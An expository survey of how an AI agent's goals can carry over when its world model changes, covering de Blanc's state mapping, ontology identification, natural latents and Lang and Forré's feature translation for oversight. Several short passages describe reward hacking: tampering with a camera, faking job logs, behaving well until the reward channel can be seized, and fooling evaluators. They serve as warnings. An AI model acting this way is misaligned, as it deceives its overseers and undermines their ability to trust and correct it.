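De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and the matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state.

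To carry U over, de Blanc looks for a function φ from the new states to the old ones, and gives a new state s the utility U(φ(s)). (An interpretation runs in the same direction, since it turns any model of the new theory into a model of the old one.) A new state may resemble several old ones, so φ can assign it a probability for each. Its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

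De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to such a matching. This last requirement matters most, because two good models of the same reality should resemble each other.

To make this precise, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new ones. It need not be an exact inverse of φ. Together, the two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. To predict what an action does in a new state, we can translate the state with φ, apply the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. So for every action x,

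φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ should be close to T₁ˣ
φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ

The two models should also lead the agent to expect the same observations:

A₀ φ should be close to A₁
A₁ φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀

De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gives less probability to what actually happens. A program then adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total as small as it can. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the terms for observations, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. The conditions above follow the paper's verbal description.)

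### From four cells to five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The second column of this table gives the best φ that the program found. The other columns give the utilities that follow from it, first for the agent's own goal and then for a different one, "stand in the third cell".

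| New cell | Old cells that φ assigns to it | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | first | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | third | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | fourth | 1 | 0 |

The agent's own goal survives, but this was an easy case because the agent can see the right end. Only one cell in each model looks like the right end, so the condition on observations is enough to match them. The same condition matches the three new middle cells with the two old ones as a group, but it doesn't determine how the individual cells correspond.

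An agent with the other goal would go to the fourth cell. The old third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no cell in the new corridor is both. φ favours the distance from the right end, because one move to the right from the new fourth cell reaches that end, as it did from the old third cell. Someone who had chosen the old third cell because it was two steps from a door at the left end would have wanted the new third cell. Neither model contains that reason, so comparing them could not recover it.

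The figure of 0.496 is also odd. Even if the agent knows it is in the new third cell, φ treats that cell as a gamble between two old ones. If the old second cell was harmless, with utility 0, and the old third cell was deadly, with utility −1000, the new third cell would get a utility of −496, whether or not standing there does any harm.

De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the new model's third cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 28%, and as the second or fourth cell with a probability of about 36% each. The old model is also poor at simulating moves from that cell. Moving right from it always leads to the fourth cell, but when we predict the move through the old model by multiplying the published matrices, the fourth cell gets a probability of 36% and the fifth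 gets 50%.

The program searches by *hill-climbing*, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the fit, stopping when no small change helps. A different pair of maps might still fit better. De Blanc ran the program ten times, found several stopping points, and reported the best. An agent using this method could end up with different goals depending on where its search started.

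The method also requires too much computation for realistic models, as de Blanc acknowledges. φ needs a column for every new state, and a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, so it doesn't apply if the agent gets a new camera. De Blanc also leaves open what to do when the two models divide time into steps of different lengths or when their states vary continuously. The method can't handle the scheduler's goals either, because a model with finitely many states can't represent an endless queue of jobs.

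In practice, de Blanc would have the programmers specify utilities for one model they understand, then translate these to all the agent's other possible models before turning the agent on. This would give the agent a complete utility function from the start, but only for the kinds of model the programmers had thought to include.

### Caring only about observations

An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about what it observes, since the possible sequences of observations stay the same however it explains them. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. It considers every computable explanation of its inputs and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward through a special input channel.

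De Blanc objects that we build agents to change the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes we want, one that the agent may learn to manipulate. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes an agent that is rewarded when a video camera shows smiling human faces. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Its programmers could punish it for tampering, but this might only teach it to behave well until it could take over the reward channel permanently.

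As Soares points out, such an agent pursues the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward, and designers can rarely be sure that it is. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on a search program that had to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. If we gave the scheduler the goal "the log shows that every job has finished", it could write the log entries itself.

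### Keeping the first ontology forever

The agent could instead keep describing the world in its original terms, whatever it observes. In a standard example, *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks how to build an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical case in which programmers know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei. The agent they build considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, so it can always apply its utility function, which counts the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours.

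When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer. It is hard to say what it would do, but we have no reason to expect it to make diamonds in ours.

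This agent's goal has kept its exact meaning. But according to Arbital, the agent behaves just like one that understands quantum physics and cares only about diamonds made of indivisible atoms, which don't exist. Similarly, a scheduler that insisted on jobs could explain the threads it observed as the output of a hidden machine that had jobs, and work only on that machine's queue.

### Looking for the old objects in the new model

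If the agent adopts the new model, it can search that model for whatever corresponds to the old objects. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call this problem *ontology identification* and also ask what kinds of model allow such a search.

Each of AIXI's models is a program that predicts the agent's inputs. We know what the program's output means but not what anything inside it means. Arbital gives the extreme example of a program that simulates a whole universe, in which a civilization evolves and works out the predictions. That civilization's thoughts might include an estimate of how much diamond the agent's own world contains, but we have no general rule for finding it.

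Arbital therefore suggests restricting the agent to models in a language we can read, such as networks of causes and effects. The agent could then search a model for objects that fit a description. To find the carbon atoms in a diamond, it might look for objects that have six parts of one kind (electrons), six of a second (protons) and six of a third (neutrons), all close together, and that share parts of the first kind with four similar objects. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed.

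The agent could also identify diamonds by looking for whatever causes the pictures of diamonds that its programmers show it, but the camera is one of those causes too. Arbital also credits Christiano with a stranger problem. If the agent can reason about distant superintelligences, it has to consider that they may be running many simulated copies of it. They could then make the most probable cause of its pictures anything they liked.

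When a search finds several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. But it would first have to find its programmers in the new model, which is the same problem again.

Even a good search may leave questions that the old goal didn't settle. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so a definition of diamond written by someone who had never heard of neutrons doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts. In the scheduler's case, a thread might return a job's result and leave another thread running to clean up. Whether the job has finished then depends on why someone wanted it finished, and they may never have thought about this case. Arbital compares these questions to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, and argues that answering them partly means deciding what to value.

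A commenter on Arbital's page argues that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. In the commenter's view, nobody should define what is valuable by hand in the terms of one physical theory, because that approach would fail for other reasons too. An agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could learn in the same way what a programmer is under a new physics. This is a fair criticism of the example, and learning does seem a better way to give an agent its concepts. But an agent that has learned the word "diamond" from examples still has to apply it to cases unlike any of them, and two agents that fit the examples equally well may classify those cases differently.

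The commenter's proposal works if the agent learns a concept that it would recognize under any good theory. The agent needs such concepts for more than discoveries in physics. According to Arbital, it is likely to meet the problem much earlier, when it finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which one agent's concept must reappear in another agent's model. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains these observations with *latent variables*, quantities in the model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Alice and Bob may use quite different ones. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions:

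- *Mediation:* given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that once we know Λ, neither tells us anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy:* we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to being a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region. Once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other. For the scheduler, suppose that two disks each record whether job 3 has finished, and that their other entries are unrelated. Then "job 3 has finished" is a natural latent for the contents of the two disks.

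Bob's latent variable, M, only has to satisfy mediation, because a good model should explain why X₁ and X₂ are related. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ satisfies both mediation and redundancy, then any such M determines Λ. They also prove that without redundancy Alice has no such guarantee.

To see why natural latents carry over, suppose Λ is natural. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

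Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Given any value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. But these two are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. So Λ has only one possible value for each value of M.

For the other direction, suppose Alice's Λ is a function of M whichever M Bob chooses. He could choose X₁ as his latent variable, which satisfies mediation because once we know X₁ we have nothing more to learn from it. Λ must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ too. Λ therefore satisfies redundancy, which requires it to be a function of each.

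If Alice's utility U depends only on Λ, and g gives Λ from M, then Bob can evaluate her goal in his model as U(g(M)). This has the same form as de Blanc's U(φ(s)), but g doesn't average over several old states. Alice can also check mediation and redundancy in her own model before she knows anything about Bob's, so an agent could check in advance whether its goal would carry over to a new model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could do this to learn which of their concepts will carry over into future theories.

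The approach suits human goals better than one based on complete states of the world. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, people's values depend on latent variables in their own models, not on the low-level state of the whole universe.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Real concepts rarely meet the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of the theorem that allows for errors, which they measure in bits of entropy. Complete certainty is 0 bits, and the uncertainty about a fair coin toss is 1 bit.

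In their example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

The median of the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because Carol can usually infer it from the second batch. Her remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from 1,000 flips, so she is in real doubt about the median only if the bias is that close to one half. This has a probability of about 6%, and her uncertainty is then about 1 bit, which gives a rough average of 0.06 bits.

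The theorem adds the error in mediation to twice the error in redundancy. It implies that if we know the bias, our remaining uncertainty about the median is at most about 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors separately reduces this bound to 0.058 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't explain how closely the batches are related. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and we couldn't have predicted that just from knowing that heads was more common. The bias explains this similarity, but we can't work out its exact value from 1,000 flips. A rounded bias is easier to recover from a single batch, but it no longer fully accounts for the similarity. Wentworth and Lorell therefore count the bias of a coin or a die only as an approximate natural latent.

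### When the guarantee fails

There may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know that shared value. Suppose two lights show whether job 3 has finished, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Any combination of the two lights is possible, so a function of one can always equal a function of the other only if both functions are constant. The lights are still correlated when all we know is a constant, so they have no exact natural latent. They become independent once we know whether job 3 has finished, but the same is true once we know the first light. Bob could therefore use the first light as his latent variable, and his model might then contain nothing that determines whether the job has finished.

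More evidence can help. If each light gave 1,000 readings with independent errors, the majority reading from either light would almost certainly be right, and "job 3 has finished" would be very close to a natural latent. The settling goal is harder to rescue, because no finite log can confirm it unless the scheduler's model already rules out later changes.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also strong, because an agent usually adopts a new model to get better predictions. In the corridor, for example, the old model predicts three steps from one end to the other and the new model predicts four. The theorem applies only to parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly.

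Two agents can make nearly the same predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers two possibilities for a pair of strings, each a million bits long. If the second string is a copy of the first, the whole string is a natural latent. If the strings are unrelated, there is no correlation to explain, so the natural latent is a constant. Suppose Alice is almost sure the strings are copies and gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, while Bob is almost sure they are unrelated and gives copies a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is then at most about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the length of the strings. Yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. A single pair of strings would show which of them was right, so the example is most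 worrying for predictions that the agents haven't yet been able to test.

Even when the guarantee holds, it shows only that the function g exists. The agents still have to find it, and g may take a long time to compute. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell point out that if people use their words for natural latents, translation is possible in principle, but someone still has to work out which word stands for which latent.

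They have also studied a weaker form of redundancy, which doesn't require Λ to be a function of the observations. It requires only that once we know either X₁ or X₂, learning the other gives us no more information about Λ. Such latents are easier to look for in data, according to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. That post announced a proof that whenever one of them exists, at least approximately, so does a natural latent in the stricter sense. Two researchers, Alfred and Jeremy, spent about 20 hours working through the proof and reported a fatal flaw in one step in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A new proof appeared in August 2026.

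### Translating a person's concepts

An agent may also need to translate between its own concepts and those of the person who judges its work. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat an ontology as a list of *features*. For each complete record of what an AI system did, the ontology gives a number for how strongly each feature is present. A person's values are a list of numbers, one for each feature. To score a record, we multiply each feature's strength by its value and add the results.

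Suppose someone judges the scheduler by two features, the number of jobs finished and the hours of delay, with values of 5 per job and −2 per hour. The scheduler's own features are the number of short jobs finished, the number of long jobs finished, and the minutes of delay. To get the person's features from these, we add the first two and divide the third by 60. This is a *linear ontology translation*. We can also use it to express the person's values in the scheduler's terms, as 5 for each short job, 5 for each long job, and −1/30 for each minute of delay. In general, if a matrix Ψ turns the new features into the old ones, and R is the list of old values, then the new values are ΨᵀR, where Ψᵀ is Ψ with its rows and columns exchanged.

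Not every translation is linear. Suppose a job consists of two threads and finishes only when both do, and the scheduler's only features are whether each thread has finished. A linear translation would have to score each finished thread as 0, because one thread alone doesn't finish the job. It would then score both together as 0 + 0 = 0, when the score should be 1. We can fix this by adding a third feature, "both threads have finished".

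A system with very many features is therefore more likely to have a linear translation from its features to a person's. Lang and Forré hope that large AI models have enough features for this. They cite research on *sparse autoencoders*, which map a language model's internal activity to features people can interpret, and note that these maps are also linear. They propose using a large model's internal representations in place of the person's own concepts, but describe the proposal as preliminary.

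The person's judgement also depends on what they believe the system did. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand had grasped it. Lang and Forré would treat that approval as approval of grasping the ball, which is what the evaluators believed they saw. The translation must therefore also work for beliefs. If the system estimates, in terms of its own features, what a person would believe after seeing a video, translating that estimate should give what the person actually believes.

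Lang and Forré prove that when such a translation exists, the system can represent the person's true values and all their feedback. To learn those values, it also needs enough feedback to rule out the alternatives. In one of their examples, a programmer reviews pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. This feedback fits someone who likes security flaws as well as someone who hates them, so a system that learned from it might reward flaws. Feedback on one more piece of code, in which the programmer does notice a flaw, is enough to distinguish between the two. A system with more features is more likely to have a translation, but it can also need more feedback because it can have more alternatives to rule out.

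Lang and Forré assume that a translation exists, whereas the theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which one must exist. But a linear translation is easy to compute once we have it, and the function g may not be easy to compute.

Neither approach gives the scheduler a way to value something that the old features left out. Suppose its new model also includes the machine's temperature, which isn't one of the person's two features. The translation gives temperature a value of 0, so the scheduler would overheat the machine to finish one more job. De Blanc's φ has the same limitation, since two new states that correspond to the same old state always get the same utility.
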